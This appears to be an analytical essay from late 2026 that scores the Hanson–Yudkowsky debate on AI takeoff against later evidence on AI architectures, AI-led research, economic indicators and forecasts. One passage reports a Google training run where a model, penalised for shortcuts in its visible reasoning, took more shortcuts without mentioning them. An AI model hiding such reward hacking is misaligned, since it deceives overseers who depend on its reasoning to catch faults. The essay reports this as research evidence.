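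Korinek agrees that the effects haven't arrived yet. "From big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet," he told Cole. He thinks this is partly because companies are still working out how to use the tools and partly because the output of office work is hard to measure. Investment in AI had grown 2.5-fold a year for two years, which he thought would be hard to justify if AI stopped improving.

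Both men now work for Anthropic, which has a stake in how people see AI's future. Jones disclosed that the company approached him only after his essay reached the proof stage, so the job can't have shaped the essay's argument.

The sharpest challenge to the weak-links forecasts comes from a blogger outside the profession who had heard Jones speak. In Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger thinks robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030. After that, energy shortages might still limit growth, but worker shortages would not, and σ for tasks that people do would no longer matter. Jones and Tonetti's data on automation end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show whether AI has changed the trend.

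The blogger attributes almost all of the difference between the two growth forecasts to when such robots arrive. Economists who accept the weak-links model therefore need a separate forecast of AI's abilities. If a robot could rewire an old house in 2030, most of the slow forecasts would be wrong.

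## Scoring the claims about how AI would be built

Between 2008 and 2013, Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about how people would build AI, including what it would learn from, how much hardware it would need and whether rivals could copy it. Unlike forecasts about whether a robot will be able to rewire an old house in 2030, many of these claims can already be judged, though not the central one about foom.

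### A scorecard from 2023

The most detailed attempt to score the debate is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a post on LessWrong. To avoid picking out either man's best or worst moments, the post scored only the 700-page volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky, and considered only predictions on which strong evidence had since arrived. It compared how surprised a believer in each man's view would have been by what happened.

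The author thought five claims were fairly easy to call. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of facts, was not a promising route to AI, and that designed AI would come before ems (brain emulations). Hanson was right on the other three:

- AI systems would be able to share what they had learned.
- Improvements to one AI project would help others.
- Computing power would matter at least as much as clever algorithms.

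Two more claims were too vague to score. One was about how much an AI needs the knowledge people have accumulated, and the other was about whether simple designs would be very general.

Overall, the author judged that Hanson did "a little better", or about the same if Cyc counts for a lot. The author says that the claim about sharing improvements mirrors the one about sharing what AIs have learned, and if the two count as one, the score is tied at two each. Even with a single document, someone has to decide which statements count as predictions. The author had skim-read some parts and thought the most likely mistake was missing a major statement.

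In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader objected that the post misread Hanson. The reader took Hanson to believe that each skill would need its own engineering, which implied that deep learning couldn't work and explained why he admired Cyc. The author replied that the post quoted the same passage about Cyc and had given Yudkowsky the point because of it. The author agreed that Hanson had expected skills to be harder to acquire, and said this could be another point for Yudkowsky, but thought the claim was too vague to score.

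The objection seems partly right. The post doesn't score Hanson's remark that getting human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture was "pure fantasy", although large language models are the closest thing yet built to what he dismissed.

Another respondent, apparently Paul Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff in 2021, thought only two matters were clear enough to judge. He gave Yudkowsky the obvious advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and gave Hanson the same on the importance of computing power, massive capital investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. On each, he wrote, one man had been "clearly super wrong". He suggested postponing most of the other questions, since both men expected the decisive period to come later.

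This summary is fairer than a count of points, except for the credit it gives Yudkowsky on timelines. His position in the debate was "I don't know which decade and you don't know either", which is hard to score as a forecast of early AI.

In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that history had treated his side of the debate better than Hanson's. He said that reality had landed "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because systems such as GPT-3 were simpler and more general than even he had argued they would be. He recalled pointing out to Hanson that people can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the volume for "car" and "cortex" didn't find the argument.

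Even if he did make it, GPT-3 is an odd success for him. He had rejected neural networks and expected generality to come from deep insights into how thinking works, but OpenAI got it by making a fairly simple neural network very large.

### The claims in December 2026

In the table, "supported" and "contradicted" mean events so far clearly count for or against the claim. "Untested" means nothing has happened yet that would decide it.

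| Claim | Who made it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that can do one hard human job will be able to learn many others | Yudkowsky | Supported |
| People will have to enter an AI's basic knowledge by hand | Hanson, following Lenat | Contradicted |
| With the right architecture, AI can do without most human knowledge | Yudkowsky | Untested outside games |
| Competing designs will settle on common standards | Hanson | Supported |
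| Improvements will mostly stay inside the project that made them | Yudkowsky | Contradicted |
| Separately trained AIs can't easily merge what they have learned | Yudkowsky | Supported |
| Progress will depend on algorithms far more than on computing power | Yudkowsky | Contradicted |
| AI will come from a small group and not from a large industry | Yudkowsky | Contradicted |
| AI developers will sell to the world and stay fairly close together | Hanson | Supported |
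| Emulations are slightly more likely than designed AI to come first | Hanson | Contradicted |
| One project can improve itself far past everyone else within weeks | Yudkowsky | Untested |
| AI can't pass the level of a very smart human smoothly | Yudkowsky | Untested |

### One general system

Yudkowsky argued that any AI able to replace a person at a job like biology research could also learn many other jobs. He compared expecting otherwise to imagining a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. In 2023 there was little evidence on this, because AI systems couldn't yet carry out long plans.

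There is much more evidence now. The models used commercially to write software also prove theorems, and people have used them for work their makers surely never had in mind. AFP reported in October 2026 that an engineer had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026).

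Specialised models still exist. Google DeepMind makes a separate model for robots, and in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running it picked and packed car parts with 96% success. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a factory would want a success rate closer to 96% than 61%. Hanson could also argue that a modern AI agent combines a general model with search engines, code checkers and other tools that people built one at a time. Still, someone who had expected separate systems for law, programming and translation would have been very surprised.

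### Where the knowledge came from

Hanson wrote in 2008 that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's facts and translate them into their own formats. By 2011 he conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind. Developers did not need Cyc's facts to build the leading language models.

Content matters even though Cyc failed. Developers train language models on a large fraction of everything people have written, and they choose the mixture carefully. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that the paper on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, credited more people for work on data (18) than for architecture. Hanson was therefore right that AI would need a vast stock of human knowledge, but wrong about how it would get it, because the models learn it from text without anyone writing out the facts as rules.

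Yudkowsky's best opposing evidence is that AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go successfully without studying human games. Hanson replied that his view had always been compatible with narrow tools improving quickly without much content. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft, a war game with hidden information, did need human games to get started.

The reply, apparently by Christiano, agreed with Hanson on this point, partly because the most useful systems of 2023 imitated experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. That reason no longer holds, because AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But the models that solved them began by learning from human text, so their success doesn't show whether a better architecture could have done the same without it.

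### What spreads between companies

The commenters disagreed most about whether AIs can share what they learn, largely because "sharing" covers several different things.

Designs have converged, as Hanson predicted. Nearly every leading system is a neural network and most are transformers, so a better transformer can help with speech, images and text. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky's "source code" corresponds to an AI's weights, the billions of numbers it adjusts as it learns, rather than to its design. If one language model learns to reason better, its developers can't paste the change into a rival's model, because the same weight does something different there.

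Researchers can average the weights of two models and get a working model, but generally only if both started from the same initial weights and shared their early training. Researchers have worked around this by connecting a finished image model to a finished language model with a simple mathematical mapping. Hobbyists have also trained small open models on GPT-4's answers, which passes on some of its abilities without access to its weights.

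Yudkowsky was right that merging minds would be difficult, but wrong to expect that difficulty to keep improvements inside the project that made them. People read one another's papers, change employers and train their models on one another's outputs. Companies can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading models. According to a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which The Record covered in November 2026, the American companies using Chinese models include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

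A lead of a few months would be more than enough for a project to complete a foom that took weeks before its rivals caught up, though such a lead is short in most industries.

### Computing power and the size of the projects

Yudkowsky thought a 2008 desktop, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a human-level mind. Hanson said less about hardware, but in a later post in the same volume he wrote that AI succeeds when "hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". This describes AlexNet well. Its makers combined existing methods and ran them on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network.

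Figures from the comment thread allow a rough comparison for 2012 to 2020. The computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold thanks to better algorithms. Training compute doubled about every six months, which is 16 doublings in eight years, or about 65,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms' share is

log 44 / (log 44 + log 65,000) ≈ 25%

One commenter thought even this too generous, since the 44-fold gain applies to a single image-recognition task.

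The balance between algorithms and compute may have changed since. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, as MIRI estimated, while training compute grew about fivefold a year, algorithms account for roughly two-thirds of the progress by the same calculation. That supports Yudkowsky's position, but less than it seems, because companies find better algorithms by running large, expensive experiments.

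His defenders also proposed a thought experiment in which someone could send either a shipment of modern AI chips or the 2017 transformer paper back to 2008. One commenter thought the paper would speed up AI much more, and that researchers could have had a small working language model within a year. The post's author would also have chosen the paper, but asked what important system had ever worked without a lot of computing power.

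Another commenter pointed out that a laptop can run a language model once someone has trained it. The author replied that the laptop models of 2023 were far weaker than the best models and couldn't learn in any lasting way. He added that Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind on a computer 15 years older. Laptop models have improved since, but nobody has trained a leading model on anything like a desktop computer.

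The need for hardware also limited who could compete. In 2008 Yudkowsky's institute hoped to build a self-improving AI with a small team. The leading developers are now companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter, which they partly fund by selling access to their models, as Hanson would have expected. Their models have also stayed close in capability. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models.

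This is still a narrower race than the broad economy of tool builders Hanson described, and the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He gave safety reasons, whereas UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, kept its tools private to take over other industries. But if such pauses became long, the effect on rivals could be similar, because only the company that made the best AI would be able to use it.

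The verdict on emulation hurts Hanson's record less than the others do. Researchers still can't reliably emulate a worm's whole nervous system, while designed AI does a growing share of office work. But Hanson had thought emulation only marginally more likely to come first, so this miss shouldn't count much against him.

### AI that does AI research

Foom depends on AI improving AI, and that has begun. In October 2026 Infobae reported that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. A month earlier Anthropic had published an estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based that estimate on ratings by its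 own models, so the exact number deserves some caution, but the ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

These figures measure who does the work, and foom depends on how much faster the work goes. Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would speed up by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

If Claude could do 90% of the research instantly, research would go 10 times as fast. But the 90% figure is for code, and writing code is only part of research. Engineers were producing 45 times as much code, but METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had only about doubled.

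Even a doubling doesn't show whether growth will explode. Imagine that the next model takes a year to develop and that each new model doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the later ones take six months, then three, and so on:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years

All the improvements this process could ever produce would arrive within two years. But if each generation needs twice as much research as the one before, every generation still takes a year. Whether research needs grow that fast is the same question as Yudkowsky's about the compiler and the reactor. Answering it would require measurements over several generations of models, but Anthropic's figures cover a few months.

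Experiments on automated research have had mixed results. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents at Anthropic to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Judging which ideas deserve attention seems much harder for AI. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, 60% isn't far above what guessing might give, and when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. If AI needs people to choose which research to do, progress is still limited by how fast people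 can work.

Training time is another limit. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* assumes that the first AI able to do all AI research takes three months to train. In simple models, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would probably take more than ten months. It could plausibly be faster if training runs had already shrunk to a month or less. Improvements made after training could also allow a very fast takeoff, since they don't require retraining from scratch. Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks or hours would probably depend on them.

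The gains would also have to stay within one company. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google speed up together and keep copying one another, the result is closer to what Hanson expected, a whole economy improving itself, even if it happens within a year. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the leader's advantage grows as AI takes over more of the research, because they can compare only the models that companies release.

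*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, June 2025) describes the classic foom scenario as the work of a small team. Everything built so far suggests that advanced AI will instead come from a large company with enormous data centres. But a large company could also get far ahead of everyone else in a few weeks, so Yudkowsky could be right about the speed even if he is wrong that a small team in a basement would build it.

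His prediction that AI would not smoothly pass the level of a very smart human is still open for a similar reason. He was talking about an AI that could redesign itself, and a system can excel at mathematics while people still choose most of the experiments that lead to its successor. Progress in mathematics does seem to count against the prediction, because AI went from school problems to famous open ones over a few years without setting off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky has since said he can imagine systems reaching or passing human level through scale alone, and staying there for a while before becoming superintelligent.

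## Scoring the dates, the surveys and the economic indicators

It is too early to score Hanson's date of about 2150, but the method behind his longest timelines also implies how far AI should have come by now. In October 2012, Melanie Mitchell estimated that reasoning by analogy had covered 5% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, or a quarter of a percentage point a year. At that pace, the subfield should have gained about 3.5 points by December 2026 and stand at 8.5%.

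That is hard to check, because nobody knows what 8.5% of the way to human ability looks like. But a steady pace also implies that fourteen years should bring 70% as much progress as the previous twenty. If machines improved much more at analogies after 2012 than between 1992 and 2012, the assumption of a steady pace, which gives waits of centuries, was wrong by almost any measure of progress.

### The surveyed subfields

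Paul Christiano reviewed the oldest answers in about May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, in a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, by Jotto999 (2022), a LessWrong post of 20 May that criticised Yudkowsky. The comment's date is inferred from a reply that was, by its own account, written ten months later and that discusses the size of the GPT-4 team, which OpenAI revealed in March 2023. Christiano thought Hanson's method was "making terrible predictions all over the place". About five years earlier, he had called the survey uninformative and put the chance that existing machine learning would scale to human-level AI above 20%, so his criticism wasn't only hindsight.

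The table extends each answer to December 2026 at a steady pace. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence below.

| Subfield | Share covered in 20 years (year of answer) | Further progress implied by December 2026 | Actual progress since the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20% (2013) | 13 points | Far more |
| Reasoning by analogy | 5% (2012) | 3.5 points | More |
| Early vision | 5% (2014) | 3 points | More, if the answer was about machines |
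| Robotic grasping | Under 1% (2014) | Under 0.7 points | More |
| Knowledge representation | 10% (2012) | 7 points | Depends on what counts as the subfield |
| Computer-assisted training | Under 1% (2013) | Under 0.7 points | Probably more |
| Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% (2017) | Under 0.3 points | Unclear |

Language is the clearest miss. By 2022 Christiano found it hard to write down a language task at which models did worse than people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, developed from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered questions. If we assume, for illustration, that language is now 90% of the way to human level, it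 has advanced 70 points in thirteen years, more than five times Claire Cardie's pace of one point a year.

Christiano tested OpenAI's model on analogies with ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used in research, and it got nine right. It missed the one that asked what "z" becomes if "a" becomes "ab". The model answered "zb", but the intended answer was presumably "zy", because no letter follows z and the pattern has to run backwards. Such puzzles are a very small part of analogical reasoning. A harder case came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in a plane. According to Wiblin, the proof used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem would have come across. Seeing that a tool from one subject fits another is a large part of what people mean by analogy. But Wiblin also describes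 the model listing every possible approach and eliminating them one by one, so the result may owe more to exhaustive search than to insight.

Machine vision has improved a great deal but is still a weak point. Christiano thought machines were near or above human level at early visual processing, though he wasn't sure Timothy Meese had been talking about machines. Yet visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text.

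Robotic grasping may also have most of the distance left to cover. The best general-purpose model succeeded in only 61 of Artificial Analysis' 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid. The robot that packed parts for Mercedes-Benz did one kind of job, whereas a person can pick up unfamiliar objects in a kitchen they have never seen. But at Aaron Dollar's pace, the field would have covered less than 0.7 of a point since 2014. Christiano thought it would be very hard to argue for less than ten points in the decade before he wrote, and these results make that case harder to argue.

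Knowledge representation means putting what people know into a form that a program can reason with, as Cyc's staff did by hand. Christiano skipped this subfield because he didn't know what Murray Shanahan's 10% referred to. If the subfield means what it meant in 1992, as Hanson's rule requires, progress may well have been slow, because language models mostly bypassed the hand-written logic of that time. But AI can now do some of the writing that people did by hand. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had taken 24 days to turn a proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer can check. Mathematics is the easiest case because its statements are already precise, so the result doesn't show that AI could do the same for common sense.

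Trials of AI tutors have had mixed results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its own tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) studied an AI tutor added to Khan Academy's lessons in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small and about the same as without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations. None of these trials compared AI with a human tutor, so they can't show how far it is from human level. But Wendy Hall's answer implies almost no progress since 2013, and a tutor that can answer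 a pupil's question about any school subject seems like more progress than that.

Explanations are the hardest to judge. Models explain school subjects and computer code fluently, but their accounts of their own behaviour can be false. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If Thore Husfeldt meant explanations that people can both follow and trust, his low figure may still be about right.

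Someone could now repeat Hanson's question for the years 2006 to 2026, and Christiano expected much higher answers. At a steady pace, an answer of 20% would leave 80 years, 40% would leave 30, and 60% would leave about 13. The survey no longer supports a wait of centuries for the typical subfield. Researchers with long experience in grasping or teaching might still give low answers, so the long dates are easiest to defend if human-level AI must wait for the slowest subfields.

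### What AI earns

Hanson prefers to judge AI by what people pay for it. According to Fortune in December 2026, The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion in September. World output is somewhere between $100 trillion and $120 trillion a year, so the two companies' share is

$115 billion / $120 trillion ≈ 0.1%

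or about one dollar in every thousand. The companies count sales through partners differently, but counting OpenAI's in the way Anthropic does would add only about $20 billion. Google, the Chinese laboratories and everyone else who sells AI would add more, and the total would still be tiny.

When Hanson gave his date, he wrote that AI's share of world output was very low and "rising very slowly". It is still very low, but it has grown roughly thirtyfold in two years, from about 0.003% in 2024. The 2024 figure counts only OpenAI's revenue, while the later one counts two companies. Forecasters who expected the share to stay small through 2026 were right, but any who expected it to rise slowly were badly wrong.

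### Jobs, growth and Hanson's bets

American employment figures show hardly any effect from AI. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a workforce of roughly 170 million. The count depends on the reasons companies give, and they may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway or not mention it when it made cuts possible. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the trend, so AI may so far have created more jobs than companies say it has eliminated.

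The main exception concerns young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that AI isn't the only cause.

Growth and productivity have changed little too. Todd found no large effect on output or employment by October 2026. He also reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. If AI cut the time for each of those tasks by a quarter, which is only a guess, it would save

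5.7% × 25% ≈ 1.4%

of all working time. Spread over three years, that would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and ordinary variation could easily hide it. A rise in growth wouldn't settle the matter either. Levanon, in *Economic Outlook*, observes that high expectations of AI have raised share prices, and that richer shareholders spend more. Some of AI's effect on output can therefore arrive before AI has done much work.

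Hanson had bet on statistics like these. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) reasoned that if software was about to take over many jobs, people would soon buy far more computers to run it. Computer and electronics hardware made up 1.56% of the American economy in 2012, and he offered odds of 20 to 1 that the figure would not pass 5% by 2025. He also bet $1,200 against $100 that labour's share of American income, then 58%, would not fall below 40% by 2025. He would lose money on average only if the chance of such a fall was above 1 in 13. On 1 January 2025 he declared he had won.

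This was a good result for him. He made the bets after Elon Musk had said that something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, or ten at most, and there was no upheaval on that scale in the labour market. But only a very large change would have met the threshold in the bet on labour's share, and that bet ended almost a year before programmers began relying on coding agents.

He also offered 10 to 1 odds against the US having more than 200,000 computer science majors by 2025, assuming that an automation boom would draw students in. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in computing fell by more than 12%, and journalists linked the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. This indicator can mislead, because once AI can write software, fewer students may be a sign of automation.

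### Slow adoption or overstated ability

Measured ability has risen much faster than any of these figures. According to Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete 26-minute software tasks with 80% reliability. By May 2026, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, about seven times as long.

Hanson explains such gaps by slow adoption. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he uses "GPT" in the economists' sense of a general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity. He expects AI to take decades to have large effects, as these did, and suggests watching economic growth and the share of people who work. The post quotes Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business, as expecting generative AI to spread faster because it travels over the internet and people can use it in plain language.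 Hanson replies that getting value from AI takes far more than easy access and plain language, and that many who had tried found it hard.

Others accept this explanation without accepting Hanson's dates. Levanon thinks the biggest gains will come when firms redesign how they work, which many have started and few have finished. Moll and Imas point out that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ended in February 2026, economists expected AI to become much more capable by 2030 while output, productivity and labor force participation stayed close to their historical trends. They gave exceptionally rapid progress in AI a 14% chance. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) shows that published forecasts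 of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%, so economic theory alone doesn't seem to narrow the answer much.

The other explanation is that tests overstate what AI can do. Windows on Theory calls this "benchmark bias". Test tasks come with clear instructions and an easy way to score them, and most work has neither. Wiblin collected several attempts to measure the difference, as of July 2026:

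| Test | What AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Short, well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to the best model's less than 5% of the time |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of office work with thousands of untidy files | The best model completed everything in about 3% of cases |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, when a good human player might make over $60,000 |
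| A café in Stockholm | Run a real business | Cash fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| A shop in San Francisco | Run a real business | Cash fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

The GDPval result probably overstates how well AI did, because AI did the grading. The café's AI manager dealt with Swedish bureaucracy and ordered supplies, but it sometimes missed the deadline for ordering the next day's food, and it bought 120 eggs for a café that has no way to cook them. Many cafés run by people also fail, so the loss after two months is weaker evidence against the AI manager than the egg order.

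These businesses help to separate the two explanations. Slow adoption can't have held the café back, because the company behind the trial had already put AI in charge. In programming, tens of thousands of people took up coding agents within weeks of the tools becoming good enough in December 2025. Both cases suggest that much of the gap is still due to limited ability, at least on long and untidy jobs. That supports Hanson's view that AI has further to go than demonstrations suggest, but it weakens his argument that adoption will take decades, because people may adopt AI quickly once it can do the rest of the job. However, programmers adopt software unusually quickly, and a hospital or a ministry would probably take longer.

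Wiblin thinks that whether AI is improving faster at tidy or untidy tasks is one of the few questions that matter most for predicting when AI will have large effects on society. No existing test can compare the two. If the gap between them is closing, economic statistics could start to change quite soon.

### How other forecasters did

Others besides Hanson expected slower progress. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026,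 and that November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

People who are good at forecasting politics did no better. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics, but thinks their best arguments are about how fast and how much AI will change the world, not the direction of change.

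"Almost everyone" is a little too strong, because the result depends on who is asked and how far ahead they forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers forecasts for that year alone. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on most of the other tests. Their one clear miss was on a test of hacking skills, where they underestimated the score by 20 points. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise describes the combined forecasts for 2025 as about right on test scores and too low on revenue. These forecasters chose to fill in a survey about AI progress, so they probably followed the subject more closely than superforecasters in general.

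The fast forecasters also made errors. *AI 2027* is a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario was about one and a half times too fast (1/0.65). If language is now 90% of the way, the steady pace from Hanson's survey was about five times too slow for language. The comparison is rough and favours *AI 2027*, because a forecast made in 2012 had much more time to go wrong than a scenario first graded within a year of publication.

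Recent revenue figures make some of the optimists' forecasts look too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that in July. But Todd's median was $225 billion, and Wiblin thought in July that they were on track for over $200 billion. OpenAI is at $50 billion and has hardly grown since September, so Anthropic's revenue would need to have more than doubled between September and the end of December for the two companies to reach even Wiblin's figure.

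Hanson made no forecasts of test scores, so nobody can place him in these rankings directly. He was right about employment and growth, as were most of the people who expected much faster progress in AI. Todd had also written that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

### Has the AI boom gone bust?

Hanson wrote in 2016 that the boom "must soon bust". Ten years later the AI industry is many times larger, and even a bust now would come too late to count as soon. His reason was that AI could not "remake the world economy in two decades", as he thought investors were hoping. That claim has held up better. The two decades end in 2036, and so far machines have come nowhere near taking half of all jobs.

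He repeated the forecast in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, probably in 2025, judging by a commenter's valuation of OpenAI at $300 billion. He counted four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose and fell roughly together. The first three ended in about 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expected the fourth to end "soon".

Shares fell in autumn 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to 24,315, about 12% below its October record. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187. The decline was sharp but small compared with earlier busts. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value after its 2000 peak.

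A crash needs a definition before anyone can score it. Two forum users set one in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staking $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. At least two of three things had to happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

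OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $108 billion in the quarter it reported in November, and would have to fall by 92% to meet the condition. There has been no crash by these criteria, but they are so demanding that share prices could fall by three-quarters without meeting any of them.

The case for a later bust is stronger. At the start of the year, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* called a crash likely, noting that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $830 billion, about forty times its annual revenue. At $50 billion of revenue, the multiple would be about seventeen, so the company's growth has justified part of that valuation. But its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Transformer also cites a Bain & Co. estimate that AI companies will need $2 trillion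 of revenue a year by 2030 to pay for the computing they are expected to want. Reaching that from $115 billion would take about four doublings, or one a year.

Hanson's 2016 forecast of a bust was wrong, and his later one is still open. Even if a bust comes, it will be better evidence about whether investors overpaid than about when human-level AI will arrive. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum essay, calls revenue growth the most direct evidence that AI will become a large share of the economy within a decade. A reply objects that the same growth could come from a bubble, or from AI that is useful in a few areas and won't lead to human-level AI soon. A crash would make the bubble explanation more plausible, but the internet kept spreading after the dot-com crash of 2000. A crash could still delay AI by reducing the money available for chips.

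### Claims that are still open

| Claim | What would settle it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No human-level AI before about 2052 | Its arrival, or the year 2052 | Open, and less likely than when Hanson made it |
| A median date of about 2150 | No single event | Open |
| AI takes decades to change growth or participation in work | A clear break in either before the 2040s | Holding so far |
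| The present boom ends as earlier ones did | A long fall in AI revenue and investment | Open |
| With cheap human-level AI, the economy doubles every few months | Growth after such AI arrives | Untested |

Human-level AI by 2052 would count heavily against Hanson's method, because he was "pretty sure" that it would take more than thirty years. His median date of 2150 is a weaker test, because if human-level AI arrived in 2040, he could say that he had always attached wide uncertainty to the median.

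In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he suggests a new reason for a late date, which is that falling populations might pause innovation before anyone builds AI that transforms the economy. Populations shrink over decades, so this could matter a great deal if human-level AI is a century away but hardly at all if it is ten years away.
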